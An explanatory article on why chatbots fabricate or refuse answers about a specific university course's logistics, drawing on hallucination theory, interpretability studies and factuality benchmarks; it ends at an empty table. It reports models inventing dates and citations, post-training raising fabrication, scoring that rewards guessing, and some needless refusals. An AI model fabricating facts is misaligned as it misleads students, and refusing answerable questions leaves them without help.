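# Invented and refused answers when general-purpose chatbots are asked about a specific university course

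## What a chatbot can and cannot know about one course

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers typed questions on almost any subject. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. University students also ask chatbots about the logistics of their own courses, meaning practical facts such as dates, deadlines, grading weights, policies, schedule and structure. This information appears in far fewer places than the subject matter does. Thousands of textbooks and web pages explain what a cell membrane does, but the date of one lecturer's second midterm may appear in a single document that the chatbot has never received.

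A chatbot asked for a course date it doesn't know may give one anyway, decline to answer, or offer advice that would fit any course. Judging the reply requires knowing what the chatbot could have known.

### Training, prompt and tools

A chatbot can draw a fact from its training, from the text it is given, or from a tool such as web search.

In training, developers run a large body of text through the model, much of it from public web pages, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The trained model has no stored collection of those pages to look things up in. It tends to reproduce facts that appear all over the web and lose those that appeared only once. Training data also end at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of the company's current models, puts that model's reliable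 cutoff at the end of May 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A fall syllabus written in August 2026 postdates all three cutoffs.

The prompt, which is the text given to the model, includes the student's question, the earlier conversation and any file the student has attached. It also includes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, placed before the question. Anthropic publishes the core of its system prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison points out, based partly on the model's own output, that the company adds unpublished blocks for web search and other tools. Attaching the syllabus is the simplest way for a student to get a grounded answer. Students sometimes mention a file but forget to upload it, and Anthropic instructs Claude to check whether the file is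 there.

When web search is on, the software looks for relevant pages and adds text from them to the prompt. Claude users can turn this on or off. Search and training can reach different pages. OpenAI runs one crawler (a program that collects web pages) for training and another for search, and a site owner can admit one and block the other. A public course page may therefore turn up in a ChatGPT search even if the model never trained on it.

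Researchers often give the model a question but no course material or search tool, so it can rely only on its training. From here on, "without documents" refers to this condition.

### Where course facts live

Public catalogue pages list a course's title, credits, prerequisites and a one-paragraph description, but seldom its exam dates. A general-purpose chatbot can find these pages through search, and its model may have been trained on them.

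Most of the detail about a course is in a learning management system, the website through which a university runs its courses. In Canvas, a widely used system, a course can be open to enrolled users only (the default), to everyone at the institution, or to the public, according to Canvas' *How do I customize visibility options for a course?* San José State University keeps that default, according to its *Canvas Course Visibility*. Other institutions open the syllabus more widely than the rest of the course. Under Stanford's *Course syllabus visibility*, anyone affiliated with the university can read a syllabus, so that students can plan ahead, unless the lecturer restricts it. *Course Visibility Settings*, a guide for lecturers at Santa Rosa Junior College in California, recommends making only the syllabus public. Whether a chatbot could find the midterm date therefore depends partly on a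 setting that the student never sees.

Ordinary web search cannot reach pages behind a login. Anthropic states in its notice on model training that its crawler does not access password-protected pages, and Anthropic (2026) repeats this in its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5. But a department may keep old syllabuses on its public site, or a student may post one to a note-sharing service, and a model can then pick up a real schedule from the wrong year.

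Other facts are in no document the model could have seen, because the lecturer has not decided them yet or has since changed them. If the lecturer announces a new exam date in class, every written source may still give the old one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models with search tools, lists cases in which a model should abstain, including predictions about highly uncertain future events, false premises and questions that lack context. The midterm question can fit several of these, since the lecturer may not have fixed the date, the course may have only one midterm, and the student may not have named the course.

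Universities that want a chatbot to answer such questions usually supply the documents through retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software cuts the syllabus and other course files into short passages. When a student asks a question, it finds the few passages closest to the question, by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. In *Jill Watson* (2024), a teaching assistant built on ChatGPT, the prompt holds five passages with document names and page numbers. Its designers instruct the model to use only those passages, to cite the page, and to reply that it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. When a student asked about Mini-Project 2, the assistant gave a due date of Monday, September 25, 2023, at 9 a.m., and cited page 13 of the syllabus. Retrieval can also return the wrong passages.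 *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every passage is irrelevant, models tend to refuse even questions they could have answered correctly. The assistant in *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) reads deadlines and grading policies live from Canvas, but when a question doesn't match the course material, it answers from what the model learned in training.

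### What students ask

*Platform-Independent and Curriculum-Oriented Intelligent Assistant for Higher Education* (Sajja, Sermet and colleagues, 2023) sorts logistics questions into nine categories taken from published advice on writing a syllabus. The sample questions below come from the paper. The last column is a rough guide, since universities differ.

| Category | Sample question | Where the answer usually is |
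| --- | --- | --- |
| Course information | "How many credit hours is this course worth?" | Public catalogue; room and times may need a login |
| Faculty information | "When are the instructor's office hours?" | Name on the department's site; hours in the syllabus |
| Teaching assistant information | "How can I contact the TA?" | Syllabus or course page |
| Course goals | "What are the course objectives?" | Catalogue or syllabus |
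| Course calendar | "When are Assignments due?" | Course page; may change during the term |
| Attendance and classroom behavior | "What is the attendance policy for this course?" | Syllabus |
| Grading and assignments | "What is the grading breakdown?" | Syllabus |
| Instructional materials | "What textbook does this course use?" | Syllabus, sometimes the campus bookstore |
| Policies | "What happens when I turn in my assignment late?" | Syllabus; university-wide rules are often public |

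Exam dates are listed under grading as the "Tentative Exam Schedule", so even the syllabus may give only a planned date for the midterm.

Sajja and colleagues gave an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, each of 38 syllabuses and asked it 36 of these questions about each one. It answered 95.0% of the policy questions correctly but only 49.3% of those about teaching assistants. When a course had no teaching assistant, it gave the instructor's details, such as office hours, instead. In a later round it inferred missing credit hours from the number of lectures per week. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the percentages are no guide to current models, but both errors show how a model can replace a missing fact with a plausible one drawn from nearby text.

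### Possible replies to "When is the second midterm?"

Suppose the syllabus of an introductory biology course schedules the second midterm for Thursday, November 12, 2026, and a student asks a chatbot for the date.

| Reply | Example | Cost to the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "November 12", from the syllabus that the student attached | None |
| Correct by luck | "November 12", with no document and no search | None this time, but the student has reason to trust the next guess |
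| Fabricated | "Tuesday, November 17" | Possibly the exam |
| Out of date, or about another course | "November 13", from the 2025 syllabus or from a course of the same name elsewhere | Possibly the exam |
| Generic | "Second midterms usually fall about two-thirds of the way through the term" | Some time, and perhaps a false sense of having an answer |
| Bare refusal | "I don't know" | Some time, and the student must work out where to look |
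| Refusal that points onward | "I can't see your course's schedule. Check the syllabus or ask your lecturer" | A minute or two |

A fabricated answer, also called a hallucination, is a specific claim about the course that the model states as fact without any basis. A guess that happens to be correct is therefore also a fabrication, and correct guesses are not rare. If the class meets twice a week and second midterms fall somewhere in weeks 9 to 12, there are eight possible dates, so a random guess is right one time in eight. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the final exam is cumulative, a random guess is right half the time. Anyone who checks only whether the answer matches the syllabus will mistake these lucky guesses for knowledge.

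An exam date that is too late does more harm than one that is too early, because the student misses the exam rather than studying sooner than necessary and perhaps turning up to an ordinary lecture. The date from the 2025 syllabus is only one day late, but a student who relied on it would still miss the exam. It is also harder to catch than an invented date, because a student who asks for a source may get a link to a real syllabus from the right department.

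A generic answer would fit almost any course, so it does not settle the question about a specific one. It is often true, and it does little harm if the student recognizes it as generic. Some replies mix the types, and when a paragraph of general advice includes one invented date, the date matters most.

Here, a refusal mainly means a reply that declines to give the requested fact because the model lacks it. Sajja and colleagues designed their assistant to refuse rather than give a wrong answer, reasoning that a misinformed student could miss office hours or a homework deadline, while a student who gets no answer can still ask the instructor. This argument is good for dates but weaker for low-stakes questions, such as which textbook a course uses, where a hedged guess may be more useful than no answer.

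The chatbot can also ask which course the student means. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating test conversations, counts asking for clarification as good behavior when the student's question is ambiguous and as merely performative when the question is clear. For a question about the midterm, asking helps only if the chatbot can then look up the course. Without documents, the course name gives the model more material for a convincing guess.

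Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to tell the user when it is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, and to suggest turning on web search. This instruction deals with news and outdated facts and does not mention private documents such as a syllabus, which web search may not help with. Tests are needed to show how well current models follow such instructions.

### Refusals on grounds of policy

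A chatbot may also decline because its operator does not want it to help, as with China's national university entrance exam, the *gaokao*. On June 7, 2026, two newspaper reporters in Shenzhen sent the chatbot Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). On one phone, it replied that the function was closed during the exam for the sake of fairness and would reopen after each session. On the other, it said only that the image did not qualify and the upload had failed. Once the exam had begun, the chatbots Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek declined the same picture. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) relays a statement from Doubao's customer service that only answering questions from photos and similar functions would be unavailable.

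These refusals don't show what the models knew. Giving a chatbot the syllabus is a practical way to tell whether it refused for lack of knowledge or because of a policy. If it lacked the exam date, it should now give it, but a chatbot under an exam ban will still decline. The wording of a refusal can mislead, as it did after the failed upload on the second phone, where nothing in the wording hinted at a policy. Anthropic also distinguishes lack of knowledge from refusal in its instructions to Claude, which reserve declining for requests with a concrete risk of serious harm, and asking for a midterm date carries no such risk.

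### Scoring a reply

Whether a refusal is a good reply depends on whether the question is answerable. A question is answerable if the course documents contain the answer, even if the model never received them, and unanswerable otherwise. *SYLLABUSQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024), a collection of questions about real syllabuses, gives "Can I contact the instructor over Zoom?" as an example of an unanswerable question, which a chatbot should refuse. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) applies the same standard to an assistant called Syllabot, which should decline all 25 questions whose answers are not in its syllabuses.

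The refusal rate is the share of questions that a model declines to answer. A high rate is good on unanswerable questions but unhelpful on answerable ones, so a single figure for both is hard to interpret. Refusals are also harder to judge when the chatbot has no course documents. *RankJudge* treats "I don't have enough information" as a flaw when the answer is in the chatbot's reference material. The same sentence is accurate when the chatbot has no syllabus, but the student still doesn't get an answer.

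Scoring a reply that contains facts requires a reference answer that a person has written or approved. For example, the reference "The second midterm is on November 12, at 10 a.m., in Room 120" contains three facts. Suppose a chatbot replies that the exam is on November 12 at 10 a.m., covers chapters 5 to 8 and is closed-book. The reference supports two of the reply's four facts, so fact precision is one half. The reply contains two of the reference's three facts, so fact recall is two thirds. Comparing the wording would be easier but can go badly wrong because, as Fernandez and colleagues point out, an answer with "Dec 15" is almost identical, as text, to a reference with "Dec 14".

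## Why a model guesses or declines when it has never seen the answer

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the resulting base model only continues the text it receives. In post-training, developers adjust the base model using examples of good replies and rewards for replies that people or programs rate highly, until it behaves like an assistant. Pretraining explains how a model can produce a convincing exam date it never saw, while post-training strongly influences whether the student gets that date or a refusal.

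### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a question much like the one about the midterm. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues distinguish facts that follow a pattern from facts that don't. A model that has read enough English can spell a word it has rarely met because spelling has regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The researchers compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a sorter by accepting only the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the sorter can't tell the true birthday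 from the 364 false ones, the model has no basis for favoring the true one when it writes. They prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the sorter's error rate, minus two correction terms that are usually small.

For facts without any pattern they get a sharper result. It extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't allow for questions from a user or for "I don't know" as a reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, state it for "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely candidates, independently of every other question. "I don't know" also counts as valid, and the training data contain no errors. The singleton rate,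 sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the base model's replies that are wrong, and K is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the gap between the probabilities the model gives its likelier answers and how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

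Suppose the training data holds 100 million examples, 40% of them are the only answer to their question, and each question has 20 candidate dates. K is then 19, so the second term is 0.105, and the third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore err at least 28% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, erring at most 38% of the time in this example. With only a thousand examples, the third term is larger than 2, so the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum error rate.

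Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model could memorize them, because they indicate how much the data missed. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 30 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she has seen only once, about 30% of her next sightings are likely to be of species new to her. Similarly, the share of exam dates that appear only once in the training data estimates the share of exam-date questions whose answers are missing from the data.

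### What the theorem implies for an unseen exam date

A midterm date that exists only in a private syllabus appears in the training data zero times rather than once. The theorem gives only an average error rate over many questions, but its assumptions imply a rate for this one. All 20 candidate dates are equally likely given the model's training, so a model that names one is wrong 95% of the time. It can be sure of avoiding error only by declining. A base model declines about as often as declining occurs in its training text, and a web page that begins "The second midterm will be held on" nearly always continues with a date.

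Real courses fit the assumptions imperfectly. Exam dates are partly predictable, since they fall on class days in certain weeks, and many universities set final exams by a published rule. A model can learn these patterns and narrow the list of possible dates, but it still has to pick from what remains. The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. A question about the current term breaks that assumption if the syllabus postdates the model's knowledge cutoff, and the singleton rate then understates the problem. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above their bound when this assumption fails.

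The bound is also only a minimum error rate. Authors, libraries and journals list the same publications repeatedly, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore also get a public, often repeated course fact wrong, such as the number of credits.

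Miao and Kearns (2025) ran a controlled test of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varying the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. Hallucinations rose almost linearly with that share. They also broke this link by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, which made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

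Base models tend to hallucinate, but later training can counteract this. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". A chatbot that declines every question about a private exam date would be badly calibrated in their sense, because refusals would be far more common in its answers than in ordinary text. Later training would have to produce this difference, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages it.

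### The score for a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. If there are 20 plausible dates for the midterm, a blind guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.05, while a refusal scores 0. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure.

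A penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, the test instructions state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the guess among 20 dates scores 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 version.)

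| Question and chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midterm date, blind guess among 20 (5%) | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| "Is the final cumulative?", blind guess (50%) | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Number of credits, partly remembered (80%) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Any question, refusal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

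The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much the error harms the user, so it should be higher for an exam date than for the number of credits. Right-or-wrong marking gives both errors the same score. It also gives no points for a vague answer that may be true, such as "some time in November", so that answer scores no better than a refusal.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scale could score a refusal below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. OpenAI's own results in *Why language models hallucinate* show the effect on rankings. The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model, but makes almost three times as many errors.

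Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The model answers a factual question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers from all four models, but it also removed some right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question.

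This experiment shows that the marking scheme changes which version of a system looks better. None of the models was retrained under a different scheme, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in any released chatbot comes from developers trying to raise accuracy scores.

### Does post-training cause the guessing?

*Incentives or Ontology?*, a December 2025 rebuttal of OpenAI's account, rejects the idea that a model guesses at all. It argues that a model does not choose between answering and withholding an answer but computes the next piece of text, and that rewards can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from producing something. This description of how a model works is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and training can make it more or less probable, although no reward can supply the missing date. The scoring argument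 doesn't require a model that deliberates, only developers who keep the versions that answer.

Researchers had not measured how much post-training contributes to invented answers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so for invented citations. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Some questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for them was a fabrication. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training.

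Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. With three more versions added, including one base model that fabricated more when asked for citations, the difference was still 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer had less effect.

If rewards for well-sourced answers were the cause, Naboulsi expected the rise to be steepest where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. It wasn't, and Naboulsi accepts that following instructions could explain the results just as well, because post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, including giving a source. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

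Both explanations lead to much the same advice for students. Like "cite your sources", "Just give me the date" asks for a specific item, and may lead a model to invent an answer when a looser question would not. This is a guess by analogy, because the models in Naboulsi's study are smaller than the leading chatbots and the study used no course questions.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

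Post-training can also teach models to decline. Google reports that training examples which encourage refusals improved the factual accuracy of Gemma 2, its family of small open models. Two groups have looked inside models for the mechanism that produces such refusals.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They examined "features", patterns of activity inside the network that they label by the texts in which each is active. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". When a user in a chat asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

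"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the difference between answering and declining to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format alone switches these on, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer.

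The mechanism responds to the name, so a model may answer because it recognizes the name even when it doesn't know the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined.

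Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found something similar in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four kinds of entity, one component was active mainly on known entities and another mainly on unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated the first, and an invented player, "Wilson Brown", activated the second.

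Both groups then altered these patterns while the model was running, or removed one from the network, to see whether the replies changed.

| Study and model | Question | Change inside the model | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin's sport | Stronger "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Same | Michael Jordan's sport | Weaker "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
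| Same | Michael Jordan's sport | Stronger "unknown name" features | Still no refusal |
| Same | A paper by Josh Batson | Stronger "known answer" features | A hallucination |
| Same | A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Much weaker "known answer" features | Eventually a refusal |
| Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 100 questions about unknown entities | Stronger "unknown entity" component | Refusals almost every time |
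| Same | Same | Stronger "known entity" component | Slightly fewer refusals |
| Same | Same | No "unknown entity" component | Far fewer refusals |

These changes are better evidence than a correlation because they let the researchers produce refusals and hallucinations at will. Ferrando and colleagues also compared their results with the effect of ten randomly chosen components. But their changes were large, in Gemma 2 about twice the usual size of the network's activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong changes and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. These models all date from 2024, and neither study shows that the newest ones work the same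 way.

### What later studies changed

The two studies suggest that a model declines when it does not recognize a name, but work from 2026 shows that recognition and refusal are separate steps and that the refusal step can fail.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests Bielik, a Polish family of language models, on the names of famous and invented athletes. Even in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of name almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. Yet the models hardly ever declined, and wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist. The prompt doesn't explain this, because Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones. It also declined every time for 7 of 42 famous athletes, where refusing was unhelpful. Whether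 a chatbot says that it lacks a course's exam date may therefore depend less on whether its internal activity marks the course as unfamiliar than on whether its training linked that signal to refusing.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, also found evidence that models fabricate mainly when they put an answer into words. Signals inside the models, especially those trained to reason at length, tracked fairly consistently whether a problem had a solution. When prompts hinted more strongly that a problem might be unsolvable, the models declined more of the unsolvable problems and only slightly more of the solvable ones.

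*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) revises the theory differently, by showing that missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for some hallucinations. In between 16% and 47% of the hallucinations by post-trained models, the model gave substantial probability to the correct answer, and the share rose with model size. A model may therefore have learned a public fact, such as a course's credits or prerequisites, and still give a wrong answer. This does not apply to a date that appeared only on a private course page, because the model could not have learned it.

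### Famous universities and obscure courses

If this mechanism applies to questions about courses, students at famous universities would get more fabricated midterm dates and fewer refusals than students elsewhere. None of these studies tested that prediction. A question about the midterm in a well-known Stanford course contains a famous name and probably a standard title such as "Introduction to Psychology". Both could activate "known answer" features, as Karpathy's name did, and so suppress the refusal even though the model has never seen the date. The same question about an unusual elective at a small college would leave the default refusal in place.

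*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system will decline more often on obscure entities if it answers only when an internal measure of familiarity is high enough. A student at a little-known college might then get a refusal even for a fact the model could have supplied, such as the title of a degree program.

Other evidence suggests that the split is not this simple. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Without searching, each gave a different, specific and wrong expansion. The models did not refuse when given an unfamiliar string of letters, and a course code looks much like such a string. Even an obscure course usually has familiar words in its title. Many students don't name a course. A question like "When is the second midterm?" contains no entity to recognize, so on this account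 the chatbot should refuse by default or ask which course the student means.

The mechanism may also fail to detect that a date is new. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 song titles released after their models' training data ended, and found that the "unknown entity" component was active more often on them. A new song has a new title, but a course keeps its name when its schedule changes from year to year. "Introduction to Psychology, fall 2026" would look almost as familiar to the model as the 2023 course, so the mechanism could let the model answer a question about the 2026 schedule without having seen it.

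Researchers could easily test this by asking for the date of the second midterm in several hundred courses whose exam dates were never public. They would vary how famous the university is and how common the course title is, then count fabricated dates and refusals for each combination. Some course names should be invented, to separate the effect of a familiar-sounding title from that of a real course. Researchers would need to repeat the questions on several models, because Bielik and Gemma behaved so differently with the same prompts.

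### When the system prompt makes the model a teaching assistant

Universities often begin their instructions to a chatbot with a role: "You are the teaching assistant for BIOL 101. Answer students' questions about the course." If the operator supplies no syllabus, this prompt could make fabrication more likely. It implies that the assistant has the course information, and it includes an instruction to answer, which post-trained models tend to follow. It also contains a course name that may seem familiar. In the text the model learned from, teaching assistants who reply to a question about the midterm presumably tend to give a date.

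Research on roles gives this some indirect support. *HACK* (2025) selected general-knowledge questions that a model could answer correctly, then tried to induce wrong answers by changing the prompt. The changes included assigned personas, typing errors and even instructions to be truthful. One prompt set up a scene in which Alice asks questions and Bob tries his best. The method assumes that such harmless changes can be enough to make a model answer incorrectly even when it has learned the correct answer. It does not cover facts the model never learned, so it can only suggest how a role might affect an answer about an exam date the model has never seen.

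A role can also make a model more cautious. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that prompts casting the model as an expert made replies longer, more specialized and more careful in tone, but less clear, and without a matching gain in information. A model in the role of a conscientious teaching assistant, asked for a midterm date, might therefore reply with three paragraphs on how midterms usually work and a reminder to check the syllabus. This generic answer would be safer than an invented date but no more useful than a short refusal.

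Instructions about missing information probably matter more than the role the prompt assigns. The operator could add: "You have not received the syllabus. If a student asks for a date or rule that is not in this conversation, say that you cannot see it and refer the student to the instructor." *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a system prompt that describes the situations in which a model should not answer. The prompt made both standard and reasoning models decline more often when they should, without much loss on questions they should answer. The operator could also state the penalty for an error, since the four models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

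Briefly telling a model that it may decline may not be enough. When Naboulsi added one line allowing small open models to abstain, they almost never did. Naboulsi cites work on leading 2026 models in which more elaborate instructions raised the abstention rate on hard science problems from zero to 27.3%, and attributes the difference to the kind of model studied. A university that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect student data, therefore has more reason to test the refusal instruction before relying on it.

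## Tests of current chatbots on facts they do not know

Few studies of questions about courses include the chatbots that students use in late 2026, so the best evidence about current models comes from general tests of factual knowledge. The useful tests count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a refusal and an invented date both count as not correct when only accuracy is measured.

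### SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions with one indisputable answer each. They collected the questions "adversarially" against GPT-4, looking for ones it tended to get wrong. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those where it lacks confidence. *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, reports that SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and that neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 40% accuracy on it.

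OpenAI first ran the test on four of its own models, without web browsing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before replying, declined more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The company suggested that reasoning might help a model recognize what it doesn't know. That did not turn out to be a rule, because o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues set its results beside those of gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5:

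| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, as a share of the answers given | 24% | 46% |

The last row follows from the other three. The newer model avoided errors by declining to answer about half the questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than right.

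The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the two models differ in much more than how often they decline to answer. Both models are more than a year old, and newer tests cover their successors.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a larger benchmark and adds new models as they appear. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer, such as a date, name or number. The models get no documents or tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

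A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted, as does one that asks for more context. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

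Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for every wrong answer, so a model should expect to gain by answering only when it is more than 50% confident, which is a lenient threshold for exam dates. A model that declined every question would score 0, and in November 2025 that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

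The hallucination rate excludes the questions that a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

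### Results for the leading models of late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, then added new ones. It now calls the index the "net score" and warns that scores are not directly comparable across versions.

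In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The model was run at its "max" setting, which allows the most reasoning. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. No OpenAI model was in the top three on any of the three measures. The latest OpenAI figure is from September, on the old questions, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it did not achieve the lower rate simply by declining questions it could have answered. Another September list, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, shows Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% accuracy and an index of 43.

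The table lists these results alongside those of older models. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the three measures, the third is calculated from them using the definitions above and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

| Model and setting | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
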